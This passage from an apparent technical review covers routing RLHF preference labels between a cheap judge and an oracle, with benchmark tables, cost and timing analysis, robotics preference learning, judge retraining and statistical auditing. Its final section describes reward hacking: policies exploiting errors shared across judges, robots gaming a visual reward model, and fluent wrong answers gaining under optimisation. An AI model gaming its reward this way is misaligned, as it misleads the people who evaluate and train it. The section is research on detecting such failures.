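| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 | – | – |
| | 2.0% | 68.7 | 68.5 | 3% | 2% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 | 18% | 10% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 | 43% | 27% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 | 69% | 45% |
| | 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 | 100% | 100% |

These accuracies are averages over categories such as chat and safety, and each category counts equally whatever its size. Closing 38% of the gap therefore doesn't mean correcting 38% of the judge's errors.

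On average, random routing should close a share of the gap equal to the share of pairs routed, and on RM-Bench it did so almost exactly. By that standard, routing 9.2% of RewardBench pairs by u was about four times as effective as random routing, but routing 10.7% of RM-Bench pairs by u was only 1.7 times as effective. One reason is that the judge gets nearly a third of RM-Bench pairs wrong, so even random routing finds many errors.

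The other reason is probably style bias. The judge scored 44.9%, worse than guessing, on the hard subset of RM-Bench, which tests resistance to this bias. With 44.1% of all pairs routed by u, the mixture closed 94% of the gap on the easy subset but only 60% on the hard one. Random routing closed 56% and 42%, respectively. A distance score can miss errors caused by this kind of bias.

Some selection scores struggle to beat random routing. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested routing for the related problem of picking the best of several responses, with a budget that covered 25% of cases. Routing by the judge's margin captured 5% of the best possible gain. When the judge had to state a 95% confidence interval for each score, routing by the interval's width captured 26%. The paper advises against routing on the margin alone and describes random allocation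 as a strong baseline.

### Comparing at equal time

Counting calls makes routing by uncertainty look more efficient than it is, because the oracle takes longer on uncertain pairs. The judge alone took 107 seconds on RewardBench. Adding 274 oracle calls raised the total to 245 seconds when the pairs were selected by u and 208 seconds when they were selected at random. That is an extra 0.50 seconds per call for the uncertain pairs and 0.37 for the random ones.

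Many calls ran in parallel, so a single verdict took much longer than half a second. The service also limited requests to 200 a minute, so a long run averaged at least 0.30 seconds per call. Without that limit, the difference between uncertain and random pairs could look larger.

The next table compares the methods at equal time. The last column interpolates between the reported random runs.

| Benchmark | Run time (seconds) | Routed by u | Random, same number of calls | Random, same run time |
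|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 245 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| | 540 | 90.6 | 88.2 | 89.1 |
| | 609 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 89.5 |
| RM-Bench | 1,113 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| | 2,200 | 76.6 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| | 3,007 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 78.5 |

Routing by u keeps a lead of about 1.5 to 3.4 points, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 with an equal number of calls. On RewardBench, random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%, and routing by u passed that in less than half the time. The timings are noisy, though. As the budget grew, the extra time per uncertain call on RewardBench rose from 0.50 to 0.60 seconds, then fell to 0.40.

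### Where the oracle alone did worse

Sending only some pairs to the oracle was sometimes more accurate than sending all of them. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, the oracle, DeepSeek-R1, scored 95.5% alone and the judge scored 95.8% alone, while the mixture scored 98.3% with 42.5% of pairs routed to the oracle. On RM-Bench's safety pairs, the oracle scored 92.0% and the mixture 92.7%. The mixture also led on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, but only by 0.1 points.

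Combining a judge with an oracle gives higher accuracy than the oracle alone when the judge is more accurate than the oracle on the pairs that aren't sent to the oracle. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives an example, using a cheap judge called JEV and GPT-6 as the oracle. On 1,500 RewardBench pairs, JEV got 60 right that GPT-6 missed, and GPT-6 got 54 right that JEV missed. Sending GPT-6 only the 25% of pairs on which JEV was least confident, which included most of JEV's errors, gave 93.8% accuracy. Using GPT-6 for every pair gave 92.5% and cost almost four times as much.

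On RewardBench, JEV was already about as accurate as GPT-6, so it stayed within half a point of GPT-6 without escalating any cases. To stay that close, it had to escalate 11% of cases on HaluEval, a dataset of invented facts, and 90% on JudgeBench. A threshold that works on one dataset can therefore be useless on another.

The runs by Xu and colleagues show the same problem. A threshold of 1.30 sent 42.5% of RewardBench and 44.1% of RM-Bench to the oracle, but only 9.0% of the pairs that came up while training a policy. A developer who had budgeted from the benchmarks would have expected almost five times as many calls. The low rate also means that most of the policy's responses were fairly familiar to the judge, which limits how much an oracle for unfamiliar pairs could help. The safest way to set ū is to compute u on a few hundred pairs from the current policy.

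### What routing did for the policy

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one pass over 19,456 UltraFeedback prompts, producing about 117,000 pairs. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a model judge prefers the policy's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length. In MT-Bench, a model grades answers out of 10 in two-turn conversations.

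| Training | Pairs routed | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | MT-Bench, turn 1 | MT-Bench, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.5 | 22.3 | 7.98 | 6.80 |
| Judge only | 0% | 28.1 | 25.4 | 8.19 | 6.98 |
| Routed by u | 6.6% | 28.9 | 26.3 | 8.05 | 7.19 |
| Routed by u | 9.0% | 28.9 | 26.3 | 8.03 | 7.13 |
| Routed by u | 18.3% | 29.8 | 26.5 | 7.95 | 7.40 |
| Random | 6.4% | 26.5 | 25.7 | 8.09 | 7.20 |
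| Random | 9.3% | 27.7 | 25.1 | 7.93 | 6.74 |
| Random | 17.5% | 28.5 | 26.0 | 8.00 | 6.62 |

When about 18% of pairs were routed to the oracle, the Arena-Hard win rate was 1.7 points higher than with judge-only labelling and 1.3 points higher than with random routing. These differences have a margin of error of up to nearly 3 points, so either could be due to chance.

The random runs also suggest that the results are noisy. Sending a random 6.4% of pairs to a more accurate labeller lowered the Arena-Hard win rate by 1.6 points, almost as much as the best routed run raised it. Better labels on so few pairs shouldn't do that much harm. Either the runs normally vary by this much, or replacing a graded difference with a fixed 2 damages the signal on pairs that the judge already handles well. Repeating each run with several random seeds would distinguish between these explanations, but the results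 appear to come from one training run per setting.

Routing by u beat random routing at all three budgets on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Longer answers don't explain this, since at the largest budget the policy trained with routing by u produced slightly shorter answers on AlpacaEval than the one trained with random routing (2,167 characters on average against 2,189, if the benchmark's usual unit applies).

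The MT-Bench results are less favourable. All six routed policies scored lower than the judge-only policy on the first turn, although the three routed by u scored higher on the second. The best routed policy had a reported overall average of 7.71, but so did the policy with only 6.4% of pairs routed at random. Judge-only labelling averaged 7.65. In every row, the reported average is slightly higher than the mean of the two turns, perhaps because some second turns are missing.

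The largest omission is a policy trained with DeepSeek-R1 labelling every pair. Without it, nobody can tell whether routing 18% of pairs captured most of the possible gain or very little. That run would have taken 5.5 times as many oracle calls as the largest routed run, or nearly 10 hours instead of about 1.8 at 200 requests a minute.

Such a run might not have produced the best policy. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trained a model to check factual claims, once with a 32-billion-parameter judge and once with eight small judges of 400 million parameters each. Accuracy was 86.3% with the large judge and 85.8% with the small ones, but training with the large judge took 120 hours on two GPUs instead of 48 on one. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small probe trained on 500 responses labelled by GPT-4o produced a better policy than an 8-billion-parameter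 judge that writes out its verdicts, scoring 0.643 against 0.594 on a science benchmark. The probe used about 2.3 hours of judging time and the larger judge 25. A slower labeller therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy, though neither experiment involved routing and an 8-billion-parameter judge is a weak stand-in for an oracle.

### Keeping training from waiting

Whether the oracle delays training depends on how many verdicts each update needs and how quickly the service returns them. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, each batch had 256 prompts, which gave 1,536 pairs. Sending 6%, 9% and 18% of the pairs to the oracle took about 92, 138 and 276 requests. The service allows 200 requests a minute, so the first two fit within one minute and the third runs into a second. Labelling every pair would take nearly eight minutes for each of the 76 batches.

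Other projects have run into the same delay:

- *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra through its API to judge web pages and games, and the number of requests it could handle became the main bottleneck in training.
- *JURY-RL* (2026) used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to verify one answer to each of 128 questions per step. This added about 200 seconds to a step that otherwise took 100. With a language model as the judge, the whole step took 180.
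- In *SeekJudge* (2026), which trained agents to operate a computer, waiting for the judge accounted for most of the time not spent running the agent and its environment.

A developer can shorten the wait without giving up the oracle. *SeekJudge* starts judging while the agent is still working. For preference pairs, the equivalent would be to send each pair to the oracle as soon as both responses are complete, while the policy is still generating others. *JURY-RL* stores verified answers and reuses them when they come up again. This helps in mathematics, where many responses end in the same answer, but it would rarely help with open-ended pairs.

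Running an open model locally avoids the provider's limits. In the web-page experiments, training became fairly stable once the local judge was as good as Qwen3.8-27B, whose scores correlated with human scores at above 0.8. Training with the weaker Qwen3.6-27B produced worse policies.

Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold ū during training to keep the number of requests within the limit. A simpler method is to send the oracle a fixed share of each batch, choosing the pairs with the highest u. This makes the number of requests predictable, but it sends too many pairs when the policy's responses are familiar and too few after they shift suddenly. Recording how many pairs exceed the original threshold would at least reveal the shift.

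Cutting off slow requests is riskier because uncertain pairs took longer on both benchmarks, so a strict time limit would tend to discard the verdicts the developer most wanted. If a verdict arrives too late, leaving that pair out of the average is probably better than using a judge's label that the rule has already rejected.

### Sorting labels in robotics

Robotics has the same problem, because a robot's behaviour changes as it learns and someone has to compare its new attempts. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to do tasks such as opening a drawer. Their method, ROVED, can flip a label or leave a pair out, whereas Xu and colleagues' rule only chooses between two labellers.

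The judge is a vision-language embedding model, which turns images and text into lists of numbers that it can compare. It scores how closely each camera image matches a description of the task, such as "open the door", and adds up the scores over 50 time steps. It then labels the attempt with the higher total as the better one. This takes under 0.009 seconds but gives crude labels.

A small reward model then learns from the labels, and the robot's policy trains on that model's rewards. Every 3,000 steps, the judge labels 128 new pairs. ROVED sorts the labels by the reward model's loss on each, −log P, where P is the reward model's probability for the labelled winner.

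| Loss on the judge's label | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | Keep the label |
| Between the thresholds | Ask the oracle about some of these pairs and leave out the rest |
| Above 6.9 | Flip the label |

The upper threshold is 3 × log 10, so ROVED flips a label only when the reward model gives the labelled winner a probability below 1 in 1,000. The lower threshold is

−log ρ + 0.5ρ + βs,

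where ρ is the largest loss among the labels accepted at the last update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. With ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.3, the threshold falls from 1.84 to 1.24. At the start, ROVED would keep any label to which the reward model gives at least a 16% chance of being right, and later it would require 29%. The higher tolerance early on allows for a policy whose behaviour is still changing quickly.

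The oracle labels up to 32 pairs per round. It also provides the first 250 labels in every run, which are important. *Preference VLM* (2025), an earlier version of the study, found no significant improvement from keeping and flipping the judge's labels without any from the oracle. The reward model had learned from the judge's mistakes, so using it to sort the labels made them worse.

### How many labels the robots saved

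*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* mainly compares its method with *PEBBLE* (2021), which gets all its labels from the oracle. The paper's project page gives the number of oracle labels with which the two methods performed about equally well.

| Task | ROVED | PEBBLE | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Close a window | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
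| Press a button | 1,500 | 4,000 | 62.5% |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 25,000 | 80% |

The savings ranged from 50% to 80% across the eight tasks. Policies trained on the judge's rewards alone almost never succeeded, so this study, unlike Xu and colleagues', includes both extremes.

ROVED also fine-tunes the judge on the oracle's labels, and a judge adapted to one task can help with another. With a judge already adapted to opening doors, the drawer task needed as few as 2,500 oracle labels instead of 25,000. This 90% reduction excludes the labels used for the door task. A developer with no other use for those labels would have to count them too.

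Choosing which pairs to send may account for only part of the gain. When Ghosh and colleagues sent random pairs to the oracle, the policy did worse than with the full method but could still beat PEBBLE given the same number of oracle labels. That version also dropped the rules for keeping and flipping labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing pairs. *PEBBLE* tested that effect separately and found that choosing uncertain pairs beat random choice for a simulated four-legged robot but made little difference for simpler robots.

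### Whether the robotics oracle was simulated

Ghosh and colleagues describe the oracle as a person or a large vision-language model, but they don't identify the one used in the main experiments. It was very probably a script. ROVED builds on *PEBBLE*, whose benchmark tests use a "scripted teacher" that prefers whichever attempt has the higher true reward in the simulator. *Preference VLM* refers to "human feedback" but doesn't mention any annotators.

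The number of labels also suggests that a script produced them. Five runs of PEBBLE on the drawer task, with 25,000 labels each, would have required 125,000 human comparisons for one baseline on one task. When *PEBBLE* used human labels, its own authors provided them, answering 50 to 200 questions for each behaviour in an hour or less.

With real annotators, the savings could be smaller, because ROVED would train both the reward model and the judge on their mistakes.

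For a few tasks, Ghosh and colleagues did identify the oracle as Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model from 2024. ROVED performed at least as well with 10,000 of Gemini's labels as an existing method did with 20,000. At about 5 seconds per query, requesting the extra 10,000 labels one at a time would have taken roughly 14 hours.

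## Retraining the judge on oracle labels

A developer can use an oracle label just to correct one preference pair, or can also train the judge on it. Only training the judge changes the labels on pairs without an oracle label.

Whether retraining the judge saves money depends mainly on how many pairs it still has to label. Suppose a developer has bought 20,000 oracle labels and expects the judge to label another 100,000 pairs. If training on the oracle's labels makes the judge 2 percentage points more accurate on those pairs, it will make 2,000 fewer errors. At the $0.38 per net correction in the earlier cost example, correcting that many with the oracle would cost $760. Retraining is worthwhile if it costs less than $760, including the labels needed to test the new judge.

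### What happens when the judge stays fixed

Iterative DPO normally keeps the same judge throughout. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a process in which developers first train a preference model on existing pairs. In each later round, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, and the preference model selects a winner and a loser. This consistently beat DPO on a fixed dataset, so fresh responses can help even when the judge isn't retrained. In the same experiments, the DPO-trained policy's implicit rewards labelled new responses less accurately than the separate preference model did, which is a reason to keep a separate judge and maintain it.

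The old judge becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the data the judge was trained on. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) counted the responses containing tokens to which a model of the preference data assigns low probability. Their share grew during training, and the judge's accuracy on pairs of such responses fell to 58.1%.

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), the policy kept improving over three rounds when the judge was a 340-billion-parameter reference reward model. When the judge was instead a reward model trained on a preference dataset, online training barely improved the policy, and the learned reward kept rising while the reference reward fell. The first result partly follows from the setup, since that policy trained directly on the reference, but the second is a clear failure of a judge that nobody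 updated.

### The joint loop

Updating the judge and the policy together adds two steps to ordinary routing:

1. The current policy writes pairs of responses.
2. The judge labels every pair, and a selection score flags some of them.
3. The oracle labels the flagged pairs.
4. The oracle's labels join the judge's training data, and the developer retrains the judge.
5. The policy trains on the oracle's labels and the judge's labels for the remaining pairs.
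6. The developer tests the new judge, resets the threshold for flagging pairs and starts again.

If training can wait, the new judge should relabel the unflagged pairs before step 5, so that the policy doesn't learn from labels the developer could have improved.

Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues (2025) propose a loop of this kind in *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*. An energy score finds out-of-distribution pairs on which the reward model may be wrong, and oracle feedback on those pairs then improves both the policy and the reward model. They presented the work at two workshops of the ICLR machine learning conference. One abstract reports better policy results on MT-Bench, and the other on LM Eval Harness, a collection of standard language-model tests. Both report a more accurate reward model on RewardBench.

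The proposal fits the problem closely, but neither abstract identifies the oracle or gives the number of labels or the size of any gain. The abstracts alone aren't enough to estimate how much a developer would gain from the proposal, or to tell whether the energy score beats choosing pairs at random.

Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, trains a second, exploring policy to produce unfamiliar pairs rather than waiting for the main policy to produce them. In each round, one response comes from the exploring policy and the other from the previous round's main policy. The exploring policy maximises a distance score like the one described earlier, so the two responses differ in ways that the existing labels don't cover. The oracle then labels the pair, which is added to all the earlier ones.

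Jia also guards the main policy against errors in the judge. Many reward models fit the collected labels almost equally well, so the policy trains against whichever one shows the smallest improvement over the policy's previous version. The policy therefore gains little from a response that scores well under only some of these models.

Under Jia's assumptions, the number of oracle labels needed to come within ε of the best possible reward grows as d²/ε², where d is the number of features the reward depends on. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many labels. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the oracle labels every pair, so it doesn't cover a loop in which some of the judge's own labels go back into its training data.

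### Mixing old and new labels

Meta ran a version of the loop for its Llama 2 models in 2023, with people as the oracle. It collected comparisons in weekly batches, trained new reward models on them, and used those to train the next version of the chat model. Its researchers wanted comparisons of responses from the latest versions so that the reward models would stay accurate on them. One version of the chat model, trained only on responses from the version before it, became worse at writing rhyming verse. The researchers fixed this by adding the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data. A judge trained only on the newest labels could lose old skills in the same way.

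Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared ways of retraining the judge over repeated rounds. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters as judges, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated oracle. In each of four rounds, the oracle compared responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained each new judge on the latest batch alone, on a fixed-size sample from all the batches, or on all the batches.

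Training the judge on all the oracle-labelled batches collected so far worked much better than the alternatives. Much of this judge's advantage may come from having more data, since by the fourth round it had about 4,000 pairs to learn from and the others had about 1,000. Keeping all the labels still makes sense, because they are expensive and discarding them saves only some training time. Training a new judge on all the batches in each round means processing 10,000 pairs over four rounds instead of 4,000.

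The gains shrank after three rounds for most methods, and every method still showed a little overoptimisation after the fourth. Restarting from the original fine-tuned policy in every round was reliable, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes. For example, a policy that learned to pad its answers under an early judge may still pad them under a better one.

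Wolf and colleagues had an oracle label for every pair, but a routed loop mixes a few oracle labels with many from the judge. With 2,000 oracle labels and 100,000 older pairs, the oracle supplies only 2% of the judge's training data. Raising that to 20% by repetition would mean showing each oracle label 12.5 times, and eight times was already too many in the RLTHF experiments. Randomly sampling 8,000 of the older pairs also raises the oracle's share to 20%, with each label appearing once. So it makes sense to keep all the oracle labels and sample from the judge's.

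A developer can also learn the weights. DORM (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with weights based on the model's uncertainty and on disagreement between predictions, then adjusts them so that a reward model trained on the weighted data does better on a validation set. With 50,000 pairs, a 12-billion-parameter reward model reached 90.5% on RewardBench. In relabelling, oracle labels could serve as the validation set, but the developer would then need other labels for the final test.

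Retraining the judge requires both the labels that the oracle changed and those it confirmed. In the earlier cost example, the oracle would change about 42 labels in every 100 flagged pairs and confirm the other 58, if its errors and the judge's were independent. A judge trained on the 42 alone would never see a label that agrees with its old verdict, and could learn to reverse its verdicts on similar pairs.

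### Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of reward models from Skywork AI, is the largest published example of retraining a judge with human help. Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is one human label for every 220 to 330 pairs kept.

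The human labels guided the rest through eight rounds covering just under a million pairs:

1. **Describe.** Language models write a description of each pair, including the kind of task, how objective and controversial the choice is, and what a good response needs.
2. **Verify.** People label a small set of pairs using these descriptions, search engines and language models, but make the final decision themselves.
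3. **Test.** A reward model trained on labels from language models tries to predict the human labels.
4. **Retrieve.** Each human-labelled pair brings in similar unlabelled ones, up to eight if the reward model got it wrong. If the model gave the right answer a probability p above 0.5, the number is 8 × (1 − p), rounded up.
5. **Label.** Several strong language models label the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled examples in their instructions. The new labels train the next reward model.

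A correct prediction with p = 0.6 brings in four pairs, and one with p = 0.9 brings in one. This selection score is based on the judge's known errors, so unlike a distance score, it can find a confident bias on familiar material. But the search compares only the conversation and the description, not the responses, so it may miss a new kind of mistake by the policy on an old kind of prompt.

After these rounds, the developers filtered the remaining pairs without collecting more human labels. They trained a separate reward model on the human-verified pairs and used it, together with the main judge and the language models, to decide which existing labels to keep.

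The ablations cover only the first round, because repeating the nine-month process was impractical. Labels from language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Adding similar human-labelled examples to the language models' instructions raised the score by 0.9 points over plain model labelling.

A second ablation compared the ways in which people worked.

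| Training data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 |
| People see only the conversation and responses | 71.4 |
| People also see the written description | 72.1 |
| People also use search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Most of the gain from "human" labels therefore depended on the help the labellers received. Unaided labels added only 0.4 points, which could be noise because the three sets of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. These figures don't measure how much human labels contributed to the final gain, since the largest improvements came from later filtering, which depended on those labels only indirectly. Having more pairs doesn't by itself explain those improvements, because adding 12 million uncurated pairs to an early version produced almost no gain.

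The final judge outperformed an earlier Skywork judge built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 69.1% for the earlier judge, and its accuracy on the hard subset of RM-Bench was 86.5%, compared with 49.3%. Retraining can evidently remove a style bias that other methods struggle to detect. However, all the pairs came from existing datasets, so these results don't show whether the procedure can keep up as a policy's responses change.

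### Learning from written rationales

An oracle often explains its verdict, but most training methods discard the explanation. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses such explanations to train judges that write out their reasoning. The labels came from HelpSteer3, where annotators explained each preference in one or two sentences.

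The method uses one model in two roles. As the student, it is given the prompt and the two responses and writes a judgment. As the teacher, it is also given the annotator's explanation, and predicts each next token of the student's judgment. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. The finished judge doesn't need the annotator's explanation.

An explanation can show the judge which criterion it should have used, while a verdict alone shows only whether its conclusion was right. In one example about writing a story, the student assigned 83% probability to originality as its next criterion. The teacher, which had an explanation emphasising facts that a reader could verify, spread its probability over alternatives such as correctness and fidelity.

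Hong and colleagues found that some tokens are better to learn from than others. For each token they calculated

entropy shift = entropy of the student's prediction − entropy of the teacher's.

A large positive shift means the explanation made the teacher settle on one word, which the student may simply memorise. The best version ignored the 70% of tokens with the highest shifts. The table gives percentage accuracy for a 30-billion-parameter judge on benchmarks outside its training data. RewardBench v2 is a harder successor to RewardBench.

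| Training | RM-Bench, chat | RewardBench v2, factuality | RewardBench v2, mathematics | Average of both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 74.1 | 71.8 | 87.4 | 80.3 |
| Explanations, all tokens | 76.7 | 78.5 | 81.4 | 80.2 |
| Explanations, selected tokens | 80.5 | 79.2 | 84.2 | 82.5 |

Retraining on every token made the judge better at chat and factuality but worse at mathematics, with no gain on average. Selecting tokens and ignoring the other 70% raised the average by 2.3 points, but ignoring only 30% or 50% raised it by about half a point. The best setting's gain may be overstated, because the settings were compared on the same benchmarks used for the final test.

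Hong and colleagues also had the judges pick the best of eight creative-writing responses through a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the winning response to a reference answer 55.6% of the time when the verdict-only judge picked it, and 63.2% when the best explanation-trained judge did. They didn't train a policy on either judge's labels.

Explanations cost little when the oracle is a model. At the earlier price of $20 per million output tokens, a 50-token explanation in each response order adds $0.002 to a label that costs $0.076. However, the method can't train an ordinary reward model, because it outputs a score and no reasoning.

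After removing ties, non-English pairs and repeats, Hong and colleagues found that 918 of about 1,553 validation pairs were exact copies of training pairs. A developer should check for copies before splitting oracle labels into training and test sets, or a judge that has memorised its labels will seem to have improved.

### Resetting the threshold

A threshold chosen for the old judge can be meaningless for the retrained one. This is especially a problem for energy scores computed from a pointwise model's two rewards, as in the version by LeVine and colleagues. If retraining adds 3 to every reward, every pair's energy falls by 3, although the judge's preferences stay the same. With a threshold of −3, a pair with an energy of −2.20 under the old judge would go to the oracle, but under the new judge its energy would be −5.20 and it would not.

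Distance scores have a different problem, which is that they would fall after retraining even if the oracle's labels were wrong. Retraining changes the judge's hidden states, so the developer has to rebuild the covariance matrix from the new ones. The score u then falls on pairs like those the oracle labelled. This should happen if the judge has learned from them, but u measures how well the training data cover a pair and doesn't depend on whether the labels are right.

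After each retraining, the developer should reset the threshold using oracle-labelled pairs that the new judge hasn't trained on. Keeping the old threshold could sharply reduce the number of oracle calls for no good reason.

### When the judge learns the oracle's bias

Suppose the oracle wrongly prefers the longer answer on 10% of all pairs. If the developer routes 9% of pairs to it, the bias affects about 0.9% of the labels. If the judge then learns the same preference, the bias could affect 10% of the labels. The bias also becomes harder to notice, because the judge and the oracle now agree on these pairs. Training on the oracle's explanations could make this worse, since the judge would learn the oracle's criteria directly.

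*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports strong biases in individual language models and combines verdicts from several models to try to reduce them. Language models alone matched the human labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and similar human-labelled examples, they matched 93% and 84%, while people without help from language models matched 81% and 76%. These comparisons favour the guided models, because the people who produced the reference labels had used language models and the same descriptions the guided models were given.

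Their later filtering had a weakness that other developers could easily repeat. A pair could skip relabelling by the language models if the reward model gave the pair's existing label a probability even slightly above 0.5, so an error shared by the reward model and the existing label would pass this check. The separate reward model trained on human-verified labels could catch some of these errors, but agreement on the pairs that the final filter kept was still only 86%.

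A developer can check whether the new judge has inherited a bias from the oracle by giving the old judge, the new judge and a group of people the same 200 random pairs. If people choose the longer response 55% of the time, the old judge 60% and the new judge 72%, the new judge has probably learned to favour length from the oracle's labels.

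## Finding and correcting errors in the pairs the oracle did not label

A judge can confidently choose the wrong response even when its training data includes many similar pairs. Suppose a judge trained on household questions has learned that longer answers usually win. Given a correct two-line answer about descaling a kettle and a long one that recommends bleach, it picks the long one by a wide margin, whichever is shown first. The distance score is low because the training data covers similar questions, and other judges trained on the same data make the same choice. None of the margin, energy, distance or disagreement scores would send this pair to the oracle.

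Adding judges doesn't solve the problem, because an error that all the judges share can't be detected from their scores alone. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If three judges score an answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, its true quality may be 2, or it may be 1 with every judge overrating it by about 1. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires information from outside the panel.

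Averaging doesn't remove a shared error either. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average of J judges has an error variance of

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

With ρ = 0.5, four judges cut the variance by only 37.5%, and a hundred cut it by less than half. This may explain a 2022 finding by Gleave and Irving, reported by Afrin and Shihab, that choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing them at random.

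### Why training favours overrated responses

The response that the judge scores highest tends to be one it overrates. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error that averages zero, and that across responses to a prompt, quality and error are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The judge then overrates the top scorer of 4 responses by 0.23 on average and the top scorer of 16 by 0.39.

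Afrin and Shihab had five judges score 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Picking the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer to 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. None of the other ways of combining the scores was clearly better. The test was hard because the small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems.

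Policy training applies the same pressure over many updates. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that policies trained against ensembles of reward models came to favour one output format. That format appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data, so the labels gave no reason to favour it. The paper attributes this to the policy moving to responses far from the training data, where all the reward models make the same mistake.

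A robot's success rate can rise even as training makes some of its behaviour worse. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots trained on a visual reward model completed more tasks but also acted on the wrong object more often. Neither of the usual checks revealed the problem, because the success rate rose and the reward model still separated successes from failures.

Training can make fluent wrong answers more common even when the reward model never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one. The ideal policy weights each answer by e^(r/β). Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are correct with a reward of 0.7, 20% are fluent but wrong with a reward of 0.6, and 50% are obviously wrong with a reward of 0.1. With β = 0.5, training raises the correct answers to 49% and the fluent wrong ones to 27%. The fluent wrong answers gain because most of the other answers are obviously wrong and have lower rewards.

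*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that errors barely affect training when the response has a low reward or a low probability under the starting policy. Giving a mediocre response too low a reward can even speed up learning. So the errors most worth finding are on responses the judge scores highly.

### Auditing the unflagged pairs

Suppose a selection score flags 20,000 of 100,000 pairs because the judge is likely to be wrong about them, and the oracle disagrees with the judge on 8,000 of those, or 40%. That rate can't be reliably applied to the other 80,000 pairs, which the score did not flag, so it doesn't support an estimate of 40,000 disagreements across the whole dataset.

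A random sample of the other pairs does. If the oracle labels 400 of them and disagrees with the judge on 60, the disagreement rate is 15%, plus or minus 3.5 points. That is about 12,000 of the 80,000 pairs, plus or minus 2,800. The whole dataset therefore had about 20,000 disagreements, and relabelling the flagged pairs dealt with only 8,000 of them. (Some of the remaining 12,000 will be the oracle's own errors.)

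Reading the 60 disagreements may also reveal a kind of pair that the judge often mislabels. Suppose the audit included 40 pairs in which the judge chose the longer of two programs, and the oracle disagreed with 25 of those labels. That is 62.5%, compared with fewer than 10% of the other labels. The dataset should contain about 8,000 unflagged pairs of this kind, so relabelling them would change about 5,000 labels. At the earlier price of $0.076 per pair, this would cost about $600, or $0.12 per changed label. Patterns found by reading errors tend to look stronger than they are, so it is sensible to test this one on another 100 such pairs before relabelling the rest.

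### Correcting an average

An audit can also correct a statistic computed from the judge's labels. Let a label be 1 if response A is better and 0 if response B is. If A always comes from a new policy and B from an old one, the average label is the new policy's win rate.

When the oracle labels a simple random sample, the corrected estimate is the judge's average minus its average error on that sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this estimate, known as prediction-powered inference, and proves that it is unbiased.

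Suppose the judge prefers the new policy on 62% of all pairs. The oracle labels a random sample of 400, and the judge disagrees with it on 60, favouring the new policy in 44 and the old one in 16. The judge therefore overstates the new policy's win rate by about (44 − 16)/400, or 7 points, so the corrected win rate is 55%, plus or minus 3.7 points. The 400 oracle labels alone would give a margin of 4.9 points, and it would take about 680 to reduce that to 3.7. The method can do poorly with very few oracle labels, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15.

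If some pairs are more likely than others to go to the oracle, each correction has to count in inverse proportion to that chance. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the average over all pairs of

J_i + (R_i / p_i) × (O_i − J_i).

J_i is the judge's label on pair i, and O_i is the oracle's. R_i is 1 if the oracle labelled the pair and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the known probability that the oracle would label it. If a pair had a 50% chance of being labelled, its correction counts twice, because it stands for itself and, on average, one similar pair that the oracle did not label.

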